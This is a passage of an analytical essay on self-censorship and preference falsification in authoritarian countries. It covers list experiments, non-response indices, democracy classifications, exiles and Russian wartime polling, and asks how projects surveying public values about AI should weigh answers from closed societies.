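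Even so, the table suggests that some dissenters in closed societies do reveal their views in surveys. Perhaps one in five did so on the most dangerous question, and more than half did on most of the others. The coercion argument for dropping answers holds only if nearly every dissenter conceals her view, and of these seven cases only the question about Xi comes close to that.

Ranking the questions by the share of dissenters who spoke up also gives a different order from ranking them by percentage-point gap. The term limit has a bigger gap than trust in the central government, but it also has many more opponents, so the gap is a smaller share of them. The fraction of dissenters who hide their view, c, is 1 minus the share who spoke up, not the published gap. It is about 0.8 for Xi and about 0.16 for local government.

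### Iran

A different sort of evidence comes from anonymous online surveys of Iranians by GAMAAN, a research group based in the Netherlands. The surveys spread through social media and software for getting around censorship. In December 2022, during mass protests, GAMAAN asked whether people wanted the Islamic Republic. Of about 158,000 respondents inside Iran, 81% said no and 15% said yes.

Those respondents were not a random sample. People who get round censorship, follow opposition channels and forward a political survey to their friends are more likely than others to oppose the government. Supporters of the government may also distrust a survey run from abroad. GAMAAN weights its results to match the population on characteristics such as age and education, but this can't correct for political differences between respondents and non-respondents who share those characteristics. The 81%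 is therefore an unreliable estimate of how many Iranians oppose the system.

The survey is a better guide to whether Iranians will express opposition at all. If the count is roughly right, more than 120,000 people living under a government that was shooting protesters told strangers that they wanted it gone. Some respondents may have answered twice or misstated where they lived, but even half that number would be a lot of open dissent. Anonymity probably helped, as did reaching people without sending an interviewer to the door. A project that excluded every answer from Iran would miss these people, though one that included them would still need another source to learn how typical they are.

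### Can "don't know" measure fear?

List experiments are expensive, and most countries have none. A cheaper approach uses item non-response, meaning "don't know" answers and refusals, which most surveys already record. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021), by Xiaoxiao Shen and Truex, uses it to build an index from the World Values Survey. The index is the average rate of non-response to three questions about the government, human rights and democracy, minus the average rate for three harmless ones about trust in other people, satisfaction with life and confidence in the television industry. If 10% of people skip the political questions and 3% skip the others, the score is 0.07. The subtraction is meant to remove people who skip questions because they have no opinion.

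On the self-censorship index in Shen and Truex's *In Search of Self-Censorship*, authoritarian countries averaged 0.022 and full democracies 0.014, a tiny difference that came mostly from a few countries. China scored high in three successive surveys, and Morocco, Egypt and Jordan also had elevated scores. Singapore, Thailand and Zimbabwe scored much like democracies. The paper concludes that questions about the government may not be very sensitive in many authoritarian countries, and that fewer people may be feigning support than scholars often assume. Shen and Truex concede that the index can't cover the harshest governments, because they don't let the World Values Survey in.

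A later critique argues that the index can't do this job, because fear may first push people towards "don't know" and then past it. The argument uses a simple model. Put answers on a scale from 1, the most critical, to 5, the most supportive, with "don't know" at 3 because it falls short of support. Let v be a respondent's true view, h how much she minds lying and d how much she fears the consequences of dissent. She wants to stay close both to v and to 5, and a larger departure from either costs her disproportionately more. The answer that suits her best is a weighted average:

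(h × v + d × 5) ÷ (h + d)

A severe critic (v = 1) gives a critical answer while her fear (d) is weak relative to her dislike of lying (h). She switches to "don't know" once d exceeds 0.6 times h, to mild support once it exceeds about 1.7 times h, and to the full loyal answer when it reaches seven times h. Non-response therefore rises and then falls as fear grows, so a low non-response score can come from a free country or from one where people are terrified.

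The critique's simulation covers 2,000 countries with identical private opinions and different levels of repression. Three of them, a democracy, a mild autocracy and a harsh one, have the same index score. In the harsh autocracy, about 42% of people are privately critical and none say so.

A simulation's results depend on its assumptions. If a government punishes open criticism but ignores silence, frightened critics can answer "don't know", and the index works. The survey data suggest that this isn't always the case. In Uzbekistan, fewer than 3% of respondents expressed a lack of confidence in the government and fewer than 2% failed to answer, so the country scores low on the index. In Pakistan in 2001, non-response was high, yet more than half of respondents criticised the government openly.

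Anyone who used such an index to set weights could therefore get them backwards. A rule that gave full weight to countries with low scores would count answers from Uzbekistan fully and discount those from Pakistan. If a government became more brutal and fear led its critics to switch from answering "don't know" to praising it, its score would fall and its citizens' answers would count for more.

According to the critique, expert ratings of free expression are a more reliable warning sign, since confidence in government tends to be higher where people are less free to speak. But propaganda could produce the same pattern even if respondents answer honestly. Ratings also depend on what experts can see. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, estimate that visible repression in Russia rose between 2020 and 2025, while total repression, including what the government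 hid, stayed near its maximum. If they are right, an outsider who saw only the visible repression would have underestimated how much Russians had to fear in 2020.

Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, object that scholars usually decide from their own knowledge which questions are sensitive, without testing the choice. They propose latent profile analysis, which sorts respondents into groups by the pattern of their answers. This could help a project that has long questionnaires and no list experiment. The patterns still need interpretation, though, because a loyal citizen and a careful dissenter may answer every question identically.

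The teams also disagree about who conceals. Robinson and Tannenberg find the most concealment among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. In China, "don't know" answers to political questions are most common among women too, but also among older, rural and less educated people. Perhaps confident people give the loyal answer while less confident ones avoid the question. Survey projects therefore have no settled profile of a hidden dissenter to use in adjusting answers.

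Any measured rate may also go out of date quickly. In 2006, a political purge took place in Shanghai during a national survey. After the purge, expressed support among people in Shanghai rose sharply, while a measure of their actual support, built from other questions, fell.

### Are questions about AI dangerous?

Almost all of this evidence concerns leaders, governments and a war. Most questions in a survey about AI are much safer to answer. In a list experiment in Beijing, people censored themselves chiefly on fundamental political issues and were franker about economic ones. This result and the differences between questions in Nicholson and Huang's survey suggest sorting questions by whether an honest answer could sound like criticism of the state. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

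| Example question | Likely risk in a closed society | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should a chatbot sound warm or formal with a grieving user? | Very low | No government has much stake in the answer |
| May a company train AI on private messages? | Low | A critical answer blames a company |
| Should police use AI to track people in public? | Moderate to high | A critical answer opposes something the state may already do |
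| Should a chatbot discuss wrongdoing by the user's own government? | High | A "yes" implies that there is wrongdoing to discuss |

Small changes in wording can change how risky a question is to answer. "Should AI systems protect your privacy?" is risky if people think of the police, but not if they think of advertisers. Survey designers can make the question safer by naming the company, but then they learn nothing about respondents' views on state surveillance, the subject on which dissent would have been most informative.

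A low-risk question doesn't guarantee candid answers. Where officials promote AI as the route to prosperity, some respondents may agree that "AI will improve daily life" because it sounds like the correct answer, even if they have no fear of disagreeing. This could explain part of the 93% in Gallup's Chinese figure. Conversely, the almost 60% support for open discussion of government policy in Pan and Xu's surveys suggests that even a question from the bottom row might draw many candid answers from urban Chinese respondents if it asked about a general rule and named no official.

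How a project collects answers may matter as much as the questions. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa 2026) reports that perceived digital surveillance discouraged people from expressing political views in a survey experiment in Kazakhstan. Projects on AI values tend to collect answers online, and some ask people to answer in their own words. A respondent who has just read several questions about what AI systems can infer from personal data may start to wonder what could be inferred from her own answers. Researchers could reduce the problem by putting questions about surveillance last.

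No published study appears to have measured preference falsification on questions about AI. A team could do so fairly easily by asking half of a Chinese sample directly whether a chatbot should discuss official wrongdoing, giving the other half a list experiment, and doing the same for a harmless question about tone. The harmless question is essential because a gap between its direct and list results would reveal artificial deflation. A list experiment with 1,000 people in each of its two groups could detect a gap of about ten points, while detecting a five-point gap would require over 3,000 in each. Until then, applying the concealment rate for questions about Xi Jinping to a question about chatbots is guesswork, and it would probably overstate concealment on most chatbot questions.

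### What indirect methods leave out

A successful list experiment can show that about a quarter of a sample supports the leader only in public, but it can't identify those people. Statistical models can estimate concealment for groups, such as people with high incomes, but they can't recover an individual's sincere answer. This is a serious limitation for AI developers, who often train systems on individual judgements. A developer who knew that 20% of the choices in a dataset like Community Alignment were insincere still wouldn't know which ones to reverse.

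List experiments also can't separate a belief from the censorship that helped form it. The sincere neighbour in Hanoi would truthfully count "AI will help my country" among the statements he agrees with, but he might change his mind if he read more widely. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave people in China access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone didn't lead them to look for politically sensitive information. But those the researchers temporarily encouraged to read it kept reading it afterwards, and their beliefs changed broadly.

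Even brief exposure to political videos can affect what people are willing to say. Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, showed people in China short videos about a proposed public security law and then invited them to send comments to the government. About 11% of the comparison group were willing to send critical comments. Nationalist videos lowered that share by 4.8 percentage points, and critical videos raised it by 6.6. The videos may have changed what people thought of the law, or only how acceptable it seemed to object. A list experiment could help distinguish these explanations, but it couldn't show what the same people would have thought of the law after years of open debate.

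## Whom a country label covers

A project that excludes or flags closed societies needs a list of them, which it would probably borrow from V-Dem or Freedom House. Depending on the list, the exclusion or flag may cover about a quarter of the world's people or about four-fifths.

V-Dem, whose categories Lundgren and Tallberg applied to China and India, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses V-Dem's data to sort countries into four types. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for its executive and lacks basics such as free expression. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections but falls short on free expression, free association or the fairness of the vote. An electoral democracy meets those standards, and a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the government.

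Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, scores each country from 0 to 4 on 25 indicators, for a maximum of 40 points on political rights and 60 on civil liberties. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) weights the two totals equally when rating a country Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

| Countries excluded | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's closed autocracies | 28% | China, Vietnam, Bangladesh |
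| Freedom House's Not Free countries | 40% | China, Russia, Iran |
| All V-Dem autocracies | 74% | The above, plus India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Mexico |
| All countries Freedom House doesn't rate Free | 79% | China, Russia, Iran, India, Hungary |

The last row matches the figure Yang cited from Freedom House in 2024, that four in five people live in countries that are not fully free. The widest definition covers about four billion more people than the narrowest. People who disagree about whether exclusion removes a few dictatorships or silences most of humanity may simply have different lists of countries in mind.

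The choice of list also changes each country's share of the remaining aggregate. Americans are about 4% of the world's people. If a project weighted countries by population, Americans would make up about 6% of an aggregate without closed autocracies, 16% of one without any autocracies, and 20% of one limited to Free countries. Indians would make up a quarter of the first aggregate and none of the other two.

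Much of the recent growth in the widest category also comes from India. HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026), written by Freedom House researchers, reports that the share of people living in Free countries fell from 46% in 2005 to 21%. India's move from Free to Partly Free in Freedom House's ratings for 2020 accounts for roughly 18 points of that 25-point drop. A project that followed the ratings would have stopped counting 1.4 billion people that year, without any evidence that they had become less candid with interviewers.

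### Large countries near the line

Nord and colleagues mark countries whose scores are too close to a boundary to classify with confidence. They classify Indonesia and Mexico as electoral autocracies that might be democracies, and Nigeria, Kenya and Malaysia as democracies that might be autocracies. Indonesia and Mexico together have about 5% of the world's people, so counting them as democracies would reduce the share living in autocracies from 74% to about 69%. Counting the other three as autocracies instead would raise it to about 78%.

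These labels can change quickly. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for democracy, still listed Mexico as a borderline democracy in its summary of V-Dem's previous report. V-Dem recalculates its scores for past years whenever it updates its data, so a country's label for the year of a survey can change after the survey ends. The four categories use V-Dem's data, but V-Dem's steering committee endorses only the main democracy indices.

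A more basic problem is that both organisations classify political conditions, not the danger of answering a survey. Nord and colleagues class Russia and Iran as electoral autocracies because they hold multiparty elections, however unfair. A project that excluded only closed autocracies would therefore include Russians and Iranians but leave out Moroccans and Jordanians. From 2025 it would also have left out Bangladeshis, although Freedom House treats the 2024 change of power in Bangladesh as the ousting of an autocrat and says the interim government had announced elections for early 2026. An unelected caretaker government can put a country in the lowest category even if people there have become freer to speak.

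Freedom House's ratings have a different drawback, because they also reflect what armed groups do. The Central African Republic scores 5 out of 100, lower than China's 9, partly because rebels and militias control much of the country. People there may have good reason to be careful with strangers, but state propaganda is probably not the main reason.

A project would do better to use the ratings for free expression alone. Between 2020 and 2025, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Venezuela fell to Freedom House's lowest score for personal expression, after large-scale arrests or prosecutions for critical speech. V-Dem classes five of the six as electoral autocracies, so excluding closed autocracies would remove only Belarus of the six.

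### What a country reveals about its residents

Even a well-chosen list treats everyone in a country alike. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested how much country matters by comparing 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel with ten language models. They selected 47 questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey, asked each model every question 20 times, and kept its most common answer. They then scored each person from 0 to 1 on how close their answers were to each model's, using only the questions that all the models answered.

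Country of residence alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. That was at least as much as 15 social characteristics, including education, income and religion, explained together. The differences between countries barely shrank when the researchers reweighted the national samples to have a similar social make-up, so country isn't just a stand-in for wealth or schooling.

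But most of the variation was between people in the same country. If country explains a share ρ of the variance, the typical difference between two people from one country, relative to two people drawn from the whole sample, is

√(1 − ρ)

Two compatriots differ about 15% less than two people picked at random if ρ is 0.278, but only about 4% less if ρ is 0.073.

For most of the models, country explained considerably less on the 21 questions about basic values, which asked people how much they resembled a described person, than on the broader set of questions. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to the broader set may reflect a country's political climate and media. If so, a country label is most informative about the political topics on which governments try to shape opinion, and less so about the basic values that many AI projects hope to find.

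These scores measure closeness to a language model, so two people can have the same score and still disagree. The results also come mostly from Europe. Researchers still dispute how much values depend on country. In Wightman and colleagues' summary, Fischer and Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argue that nations shape values more strongly than demographic groups within them do.

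People living under the same censorship do not experience it equally. This weakens an otherwise good argument for exclusion, that the label is about pressure, not values, and that everyone in Vietnam lives under the same censorship. Hakami, Feng and Carbunar (2025), in *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations*, surveyed 384 people who had experienced censorship, mostly students recruited through an American university. Among those who reported heavy censorship, almost half often or always got around it to check information. The proportion is probably lower among people who never left their home country, but labelling them all as having heard only the official account would be wrong about some of them.

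A label does not have to follow national borders. Nord and colleagues classify Hong Kong separately from China, and Gaza as a closed autocracy but the West Bank as an electoral autocracy. Survey projects rarely have enough respondents to do the same, but they could at least avoid applying a national rating to a territory that has its own rating.

### People missing before any label applies

A survey may already have missed some of the people most at odds with the Chinese government before a project decides how to treat responses from China. Truex's remark about the poor coverage of Tibetans and Uyghurs suggests this, but it is about sample quality and doesn't establish that any particular survey left out Tibet or Xinjiang. A survey that left out Tibet could still interview Tibetans, because many live in neighbouring provinces.

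The two regions have about 2% of China's population. Leaving them out could change a national percentage by two points at most, and a proportional sample of 170 Chinese residents would include three or four people from them. A project could easily overlook this gap, because its figure for China would be almost the same with or without them.

A Uyghur farmer whom no interviewer will visit has no voice in the survey, whether the project counts, flags or drops China's answers, so critics of exclusion can't assume that including China gives her one. Before a project describes a sample as Chinese, it should ask the survey company which provinces it covered and in which languages, and publish the answer.

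### Self-censorship in democracies

People outside the countries labelled closed don't always answer freely, though the label implies that they do. According to Nord and colleagues, self-censorship in the media worsened substantially in 39 countries between 2015 and 2025, including the United Kingdom and the United States. Freedom House reports a chilling effect on personal expression in the United States, after a rise in threats and reprisals for political speech and government efforts to punish nonviolent expression by noncitizens. The country's score fell from 93 in 2005 to 81 in 2025, still well within the Free category. A foreign student there who fears losing her visa may be very careful when a survey asks about the government, yet researchers relying on a country label would treat her answer as freely given.

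In the survey by Hakami and colleagues, 176 respondents rated censorship in the United States, and 42 of them (24%) said the worst they experienced had a significant or extreme impact. The difference between the ratings for the United States and those for China was not statistically significant.

This doesn't make the two countries equivalent. The analysis left out people who had never experienced censorship, so the 24% isn't an estimate for all Americans. Only 29 respondents reported censorship in China, so the test could have missed a large difference. Respondents also meant different things by "censorship", as Hakami and colleagues warn. Americans often meant moderation by social media companies, while people from the Global South described restrictions by the state. The same survey did find significant differences between the United States and both Cuba and Iran. In Cuba, 51% of respondents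 reported a significant or extreme impact, as did 100% in Iran, although only 13 people reported censorship there.

Earlier studies that Hakami and colleagues review are more relevant because they concern people who held back their own opinions. Many Facebook users in the United States and the United Kingdom censored themselves at the last minute. People in both the United States and China often keep quiet because they feel divided from those with other political views or because they perceive government repression. Hakami and colleagues conclude that the psychology of self-censorship works similarly under different kinds of government.

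The penalties differ greatly, though. In September 2025, a Chinese court sentenced the citizen journalist Zhang Zhan to four years in prison, a year after she finished an earlier sentence. Most Americans who hide an unpopular opinion from a pollster would risk much less by sharing it. The evidence from democracies is a good reason to check for concealment everywhere, but it doesn't show that people conceal their views equally often. To compare rates, researchers would have to ask people in both countries the same question, using the same method for sensitive topics.

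### Flagging something narrower than a country

A project can attach its warnings to individual questions instead of whole countries. If 170 Chinese residents answer 40 questions, six of which are risky for them, dropping China discards all 6,800 answers, while flagging the risky questions affects 1,020, or 15%.

To do this, the project needs a rating of how risky each question is in each country, because a question about the monarchy may be dangerous in Thailand but not in Norway. Local researchers could supply the ratings, and list experiments could check the most important ones. Questions that respondents skip may also help identify sensitive topics, even in freer countries. Wightman and colleagues set aside eight questions, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions, because some language models wouldn't answer them. Four of these were also the questions that people most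 often left unanswered.

A flag on a question wrongly applies to everyone who answered it sincerely, whether they supported the government or opposed it. This does them little harm if the project still publishes and counts their answers, but it does harm them if the project drops the question. The flag would also miss rote answers to questions that look harmless.

To flag responses by survey method, researchers need a record of how each person took part, who appeared to be running the survey, and what the person was told about anonymity. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning people in the same country to an interviewer or a private form and comparing their answers. Without that comparison, a flag on face-to-face interviews would disproportionately flag people whom researchers can reach only in person, who are often older or live in the countryside, even if they spoke frankly.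 Automatically trusting online answers could miss self-censorship, because people who fear digital surveillance, like those in Karpa's experiment, may hold back online too.

The narrowest flag would apply to a single interview with signs of pressure. An interviewer could note that a relative or an official was in the room, or that the respondent kept asking who would see her answers. An online survey could record long pauses and changed answers. These signs are unreliable. Suppose 200 of 1,000 respondents are hiding their views, and half of those 200 show such a sign, as do 10% of the other 800. The project would flag 180 people, 80 of them sincere, and miss 100 who were hiding their views.

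Using interview notes to flag respondents who seem afraid would wrongly catch slow readers, people in crowded homes and anyone wary of strangers. It would miss people who give practised loyal answers. It would also create a list of people who seemed afraid, which would be dangerous if the government obtained it. Interview notes can help researchers improve a survey, but they are a poor basis for deciding whose answers to count.

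Question flags seem the best of these alternatives for most projects. They take more work than a country list because someone has to rate every question in every country, but they attach the warning to the answers people have a reason to falsify. Information about the survey method can then help explain how large the problem might be.

### Exiles as stand-ins

A project could also ask people who have left a closed society, since they can usually speak more freely than those who stayed. Survey companies normally count people by where they live, so a Chinese dissident who moves to Toronto counts as a Canadian respondent. A project that asked about nationality or country of upbringing could identify people like her and report their answers separately.

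Exiles aren't a representative sample of the people they left behind. Hakami and colleagues warn that expatriates may judge censorship in their home countries more critically than current residents do, and that their own respondents were probably better educated and perhaps richer than the general population. They also asked interviewees to pass the survey on to their contacts, which tends to bring in people with similar backgrounds and experiences. Still, a third of the respondents who had experienced censorship in China said that its impact was slight at most.

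When exiles and residents answer differently, the gap can have three causes:

gap = selection + exposure + candour

Selection is the difference between people who leave and people who stay. Exposure is the change in someone's views after living with other sources of information. Candour is the effect of being able to speak more freely, and it is the effect the project is meant to measure.

A harmless question can help separate the effect of candour from the effects of selection and exposure. Suppose exiles and residents differ by 12 points on whether a chatbot should sound formal, and by 40 points on whether it should discuss official wrongdoing. Nobody has much reason to lie about tone, so the 12 points presumably reflect selection and exposure. If those two causes have the same effect on both questions, candour accounts for the remaining 28 points of the 40-point gap. But people who leave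 for political reasons probably differ from residents most on political questions, so 28 is more likely to be too high than too low.

Exiles may not be completely candid either, because moving to a freer country reduces the danger of speaking but doesn't always end it. Many have relatives at home, and students may plan to return. Freedom House mentions the murder in Costa Rica of an exiled Nicaraguan dissident, a former army major, and describes the Turkish government's pursuit of its opponents abroad.

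Emigrants also have a different stake in the result. Someone who moved from Hanoi to Canada ten years ago may use a chatbot under Canadian law and worry about Canadian problems. Her views deserve to count as her own, but a project that dropped residents of Vietnam and used her answers instead would let her speak for people who never chose her.

Exiles can do more to improve the questions. Before their survey, Hakami and colleagues tested a draft on 21 people with experience of censorship and false information in nine countries, including China, Cuba and Iran. The testers' comments helped them remove ambiguous and biased wording. For example, they replaced "fact-check" with "verify". A project on AI values could similarly ask recent emigrants which questions would frighten someone at home and how to word them more safely, then put the revised questions to residents.

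## What each choice tells dissidents, governments and the public

How a project treats closed societies can matter to people even when it hardly changes the worldwide average, as with Vietnam. If Vietnam is left out, a Vietnamese respondent might resent the reason, her government might exploit the decision, and readers elsewhere might draw conclusions about the country from it.

### Wronging people through an attitude

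Anderson and Pildes, in *Expressive Theories of Law*, argue that an action can wrong someone through the attitude it expresses, apart from any damage it causes. A person suffers this "expressive harm" when others treat her according to principles that express a negative or inappropriate attitude towards her. If your neighbours casually throw beer bottles onto your lawn, you have to pick up the litter, and you can also resent their disregard for you. There would be no disregard to resent if a strong wind had blown the bottles out of their bin.

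On this theory, the Vietnamese respondent may have a complaint even if she never learns what the project did. Anderson and Pildes argue that someone can express an attitude without communicating it, because communicating it requires intending that other people recognise it. For example, a shoplifter's furtive glances express her plan to steal a purse, even though she wants nobody to notice.

What a decision to exclude respondents expresses depends on the reason for it. A project that doesn't recruit in Iran because it can't protect respondents there is taking their interests seriously, but one that leaves Iranians out because it assumes they are all brainwashed shows contempt for people whose views it never checked. If Iranians are missing because a panel company has thin coverage there, their absence shows little about the project's attitude toward them, at least until somebody points out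 the gap and the project ignores it.

A decision can express contempt even if nobody who made it feels any. Anderson and Pildes imagine, for example, legislators who deny black citizens the vote only to please white constituents. A team that admires Iranians could likewise adopt a rule that insults them, and outsiders will judge the rule largely by the explanation the team publishes.

The theory applies mainly to the state, which owes its citizens equal concern, but a survey company has no such general duty to people in Hanoi. Many readers will also doubt that a weighting formula can seriously wrong somebody who never learns of it. The theory gives no way to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up to avoid an insult, because Anderson and Pildes deny that expressive and other harms can be added up on one scale. They would have a project first make sure it is acting on the right attitudes,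 and then consider the consequences.

Whether a published figure demoralises dissidents or helps their government depends on who sees it and how they react, so claims about those consequences need a different kind of evidence. Russia is a good place to look for it, because independent pollsters have kept working there during the war in Ukraine, and their critics have accused them of doing harm.

### Whether to publish polls from wartime Russia

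In *In Russia, opinion polls are being used to cover up a divided society* (2020), an essay reprinted by Radio Free, the sociologist Greg Yudin argues that frequent high poll ratings give Vladimir Putin legitimacy and demoralise his opponents by making it seem that there is no alternative to him. In *Governing Through Polls* (2020), Yudin adds that the Russian authorities use polls to replace referendums and to legitimise election results.

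In *In Russia, opinion polls are a political weapon*, an openDemocracy article published two weeks into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Alyukov (2022) accused state-controlled pollsters of manipulating surveys. In the early figures he cited, two state-controlled pollsters, VTsIOM and FOM, reported 71% and 65% support for the "special military operation", while the private agency Russian Field reported 58.8% support for "military action". The polls' dates and wording also differed, so the gap alone doesn't prove manipulation.

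Zavadskaya, in *On the harmfulness of Russian polls*, goes furthest, suggesting that pollsters should stop asking about the war or keep the findings private. She thinks constant reports of majority support hurt dissenters by persuading them that resistance is futile. In her view, the reports make all Russians look complicit to people abroad, which encourages ideas of collective guilt and sanctions that also hit people who resisted. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuance in the fog* offers some evidence that people use the polls this way. It reported in April 2023 that Russian media routinely cited them to confirm the Kremlin's account, and that the West seemed to accept them too. But that doesn't establish that anyone lost heart as a result.

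The Levada Center, Russia's largest independent pollster, rejects most of this. Volkov (2023), in *Are Meaningful Public Opinion Polls Possible in Today's Russia?*, accepts that its surveys record what people are willing to tell an interviewer rather than their innermost thoughts, but he considers that enough to explain how people behave in public. If state pressure discourages criticism, the polls reflect that too. He says that discounting them altogether would mean giving up one of the few proven tools for understanding Russian society.

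Volkov also disputes the claim that the government's critics have stopped taking part. Levada's response rate for home interviews averaged 27% in 2022, compared with 31% in 2021 and 20% in 2019, and only two to seven people per survey broke off an interview about Ukraine. A follow-up of earlier respondents found no sign that people who disapproved of the leadership refused more often. The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, objects that this follow-up covered only people who had already agreed to one survey, so it provides little evidence about those who always refuse.

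His defence works better for political analysts than for AI developers. An analyst can learn a lot about whether Russians will protest from what they are willing to say aloud, but a developer needs to know how people really want a chatbot to treat them.

Some opponents of the war share Yudin's diagnosis but would publish more polls. Shkolnikova (2022), in *Startup Pollsters Challenge Accepted Wisdom on Russians' War Support*, interviewed Alexei Minyaylo, an activist who planned the polling project Chronicles with friends on the day of the invasion. He says the authorities use polls "to create the illusion of a majority", which people then join, and he set out to destroy that illusion with his own polls.

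Elena Koneva, who took part in Chronicles, told The Insider that her team added two answers to the question about supporting the war, "I have difficulty answering" and "I don't want to answer that question". About 31% of respondents avoided a direct answer, and that share rose to 36% just after the mobilisation of September 2022. Only 10–13% openly said they didn't support the war. Koneva personally estimates that at least 30% of Russians genuinely oppose the war, though nobody can check that figure directly.

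Yudin's own example also supports publication. In the Radio Free essay, he complained that pollsters had published too little before the 2020 vote that allowed Putin to stay in power until 2036. Levada had found Russians split, with 47–48% on each side, but took more than three weeks to publish the result. FOM published nothing on the constitutional amendments for three months, and VTsIOM asked people how "important" each amendment was, which didn't show whether they approved. Yudin suspected that pollsters held back their results because an open split would encourage opponents. If he was right, a foreign project that drops Russian answers to protect dissidents would be withholding information they could use.

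### What pollsters published in 2026

VTsIOM became less open in 2026 as its approval figures for Putin fell. Zadorozhnyy reports in *After Putin approval rating hits wartime low, Russia's state pollster revises methodology* that Putin's approval dropped by 12.2 points in four months, to a wartime low of 65.6%. In May the agency replaced half of its telephone interviews with home visits, and approval rose to 66.8%. VTsIOM said it had been short of respondents in some age groups and that anti-spam filters were making telephone surveys harder. These reasons are plausible, but people may also answer more cautiously when the interviewer knows where they live.

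VTsIOM also stopped publishing answers to an open question asking people to name the politicians they trust. Charter97's *В России прекратили публиковать реальный рейтинг Путина после падения ниже 30%* (2026) reports that only 29.5% had named Putin, while 73.8% said they trusted him when asked directly. People may trust a politician they didn't think to name, so the gap doesn't measure concealment. Alexander Shulga, whose analysis appears in Gândul's *Adevărul din sondajele realizate în Rusia*, argues that the direct question tests only whether Russians can identify the most acceptable answer. When his institute asked an open question in two southern regions, more people in each region named nobody or gave no answer than named Putin.

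The government loses little information when VTsIOM stops publishing. Kohanets, relaying an investigation by the Russian outlet Verstka, describes a network of closed surveys, some run by security agencies, that shapes the Kremlin's view of public opinion. Ordinary Russians don't see those results.

Levada continued to publish unfavourable figures. Its *Конфликт с Украиной в июне 2026 года* (2026) put support for the army's actions in Ukraine at 67%, down seven points in a month, and open non-support at 24%, up eight. Support was 50% among people under 25 and 34% among those who disapproved of Putin. Yudin had told The Insider that pollsters never disclose such differences between groups, because they would undermine the picture of a unified society. Levada disclosed them, so a young Russian who opposes the war can see that half of her age group doesn't express support for it either.

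Open opposition can rise without people changing their minds. The political analyst Abbas Gallyamov, quoted in Charter97's *ВЦИОМ не опубликовал еженедельный рейтинг Путина после сильнейшего за 8 лет падения* (2026), thinks that Putin's ratings reflect how many people are afraid to tell pollsters the truth, and that Russians are gradually losing that fear. If he is right, some of the increase could come from dissenters who had kept quiet. A project that had dropped Russia would miss the increase whatever its cause.

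### Learning what other people think

Yudin and Zavadskaya assume that hearing about a majority influences people. Noah Buckley, Kyle Marquardt, Ora John Reuter and Katerina Tertytchnaya tested this in *Endogenous Popularity*, using experiments in four Russian surveys that varied what respondents learned about Putin's popularity. The information changed how many people supported him, and further tests, including list experiments, indicated that these changes were genuine. Published ratings may therefore affect what people think as well as what they dare to say. That supports the critics' fears about inflated figures, but it also implies that news of a leader's unpopularity could reduce his support.

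*Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, describes an experiment in which information about other people's opinions weakened an apparent consensus. The participants were 500 young married men in Riyadh, at a time when Saudi husbands had the final say on whether their wives worked. Most of the men privately approved of women working outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of them the true figure. About 32% of those men then signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. Some months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives.

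The researchers in Riyadh could correct a mistaken belief because the men had answered candidly in private. A survey on a more dangerous subject might only repeat the false impression. But even an inaccurate figure can encourage dissenters if it is higher than they expected. In the worked example about government wrongdoing, half of the people in closed societies want a chatbot to discuss it, but only 30% say so. A dissenter who had assumed that 10% of her compatriots agreed with her would find the 30% figure encouraging, but one who had assumed 40% would be discouraged and further from the truth than before. Publishing the range of 30% to 60% would at least let both know that they might be in the majority.

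Researchers could learn which case is more common by asking respondents to guess how many people in their country would agree with a statement. This question is probably safer to answer than one about their own opinion, although a cautious person may still give whatever answer the government would like to hear.

### How outlets use a ranking or a headline

The Democracy Perception Index, an annual survey for the Alliance of Democracies, shows what can happen to results after researchers publish them. The 2026 edition covered 98 countries, according to bne IntelliNews' *Global democracy perception of US collapses*. Democracy Without Borders reports that respondents in China were the most positive about their country's direction, followed by those in El Salvador, Kuwait, Algeria and Belarus. Respondents in France and Germany were among the most negative.

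Norton (2026), an openly partisan critic of American foreign policy, presents China's first place as a fact about how optimistic its people are. He defends the survey by noting that a former head of NATO founded the Alliance, so it "cannot in any way be accused of being 'pro-China'". That is a fair answer to suspicions that the organisers favour China, but it doesn't show whether Chinese respondents felt free to complain, and he doesn't mention censorship. He also lists Nicaragua as one of two countries in the western hemisphere with an optimistic majority, without mentioning the arrests and prosecutions that make public criticism dangerous there. The same article appeared on another site as Geopolitical Economy Report's *Major study shows world sees USA as biggest threat, and prefers China*.

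*We are second to last in Europe, in the democracy index*, an article in the Romanian newspaper *Bursa*, is somewhat more careful. It notes that international assessments don't usually count China as a democracy, but still treats Chinese optimism as one of the report's strongest contrasts with Europe.

A drawback of separate reporting is that a table of national results makes it easy to rank countries, which a single worldwide average doesn't allow. A project can reduce this problem by listing countries alphabetically and printing, in the same cell as each figure, the range that allows for respondents concealing their views. A journalist would have to remove that range deliberately, whereas a warning in the methods section is much easier to leave out.

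Opponents of a closed society also misuse its survey figures. In a November 2026 talk reported in Inshe TV's *Чверть росіян відчувають гордість від війни* (2026), Alexei Levinson of the Levada Center described who Russians said should answer for the casualties and destruction in Ukraine. The United States and NATO were named by 65%, Ukraine by 11% and Russia by 6%. UNIAN's headline, *94% of Russians Refuse to Accept Responsibility for the Destruction in Ukraine*, presented these answers as near-unanimous denial.

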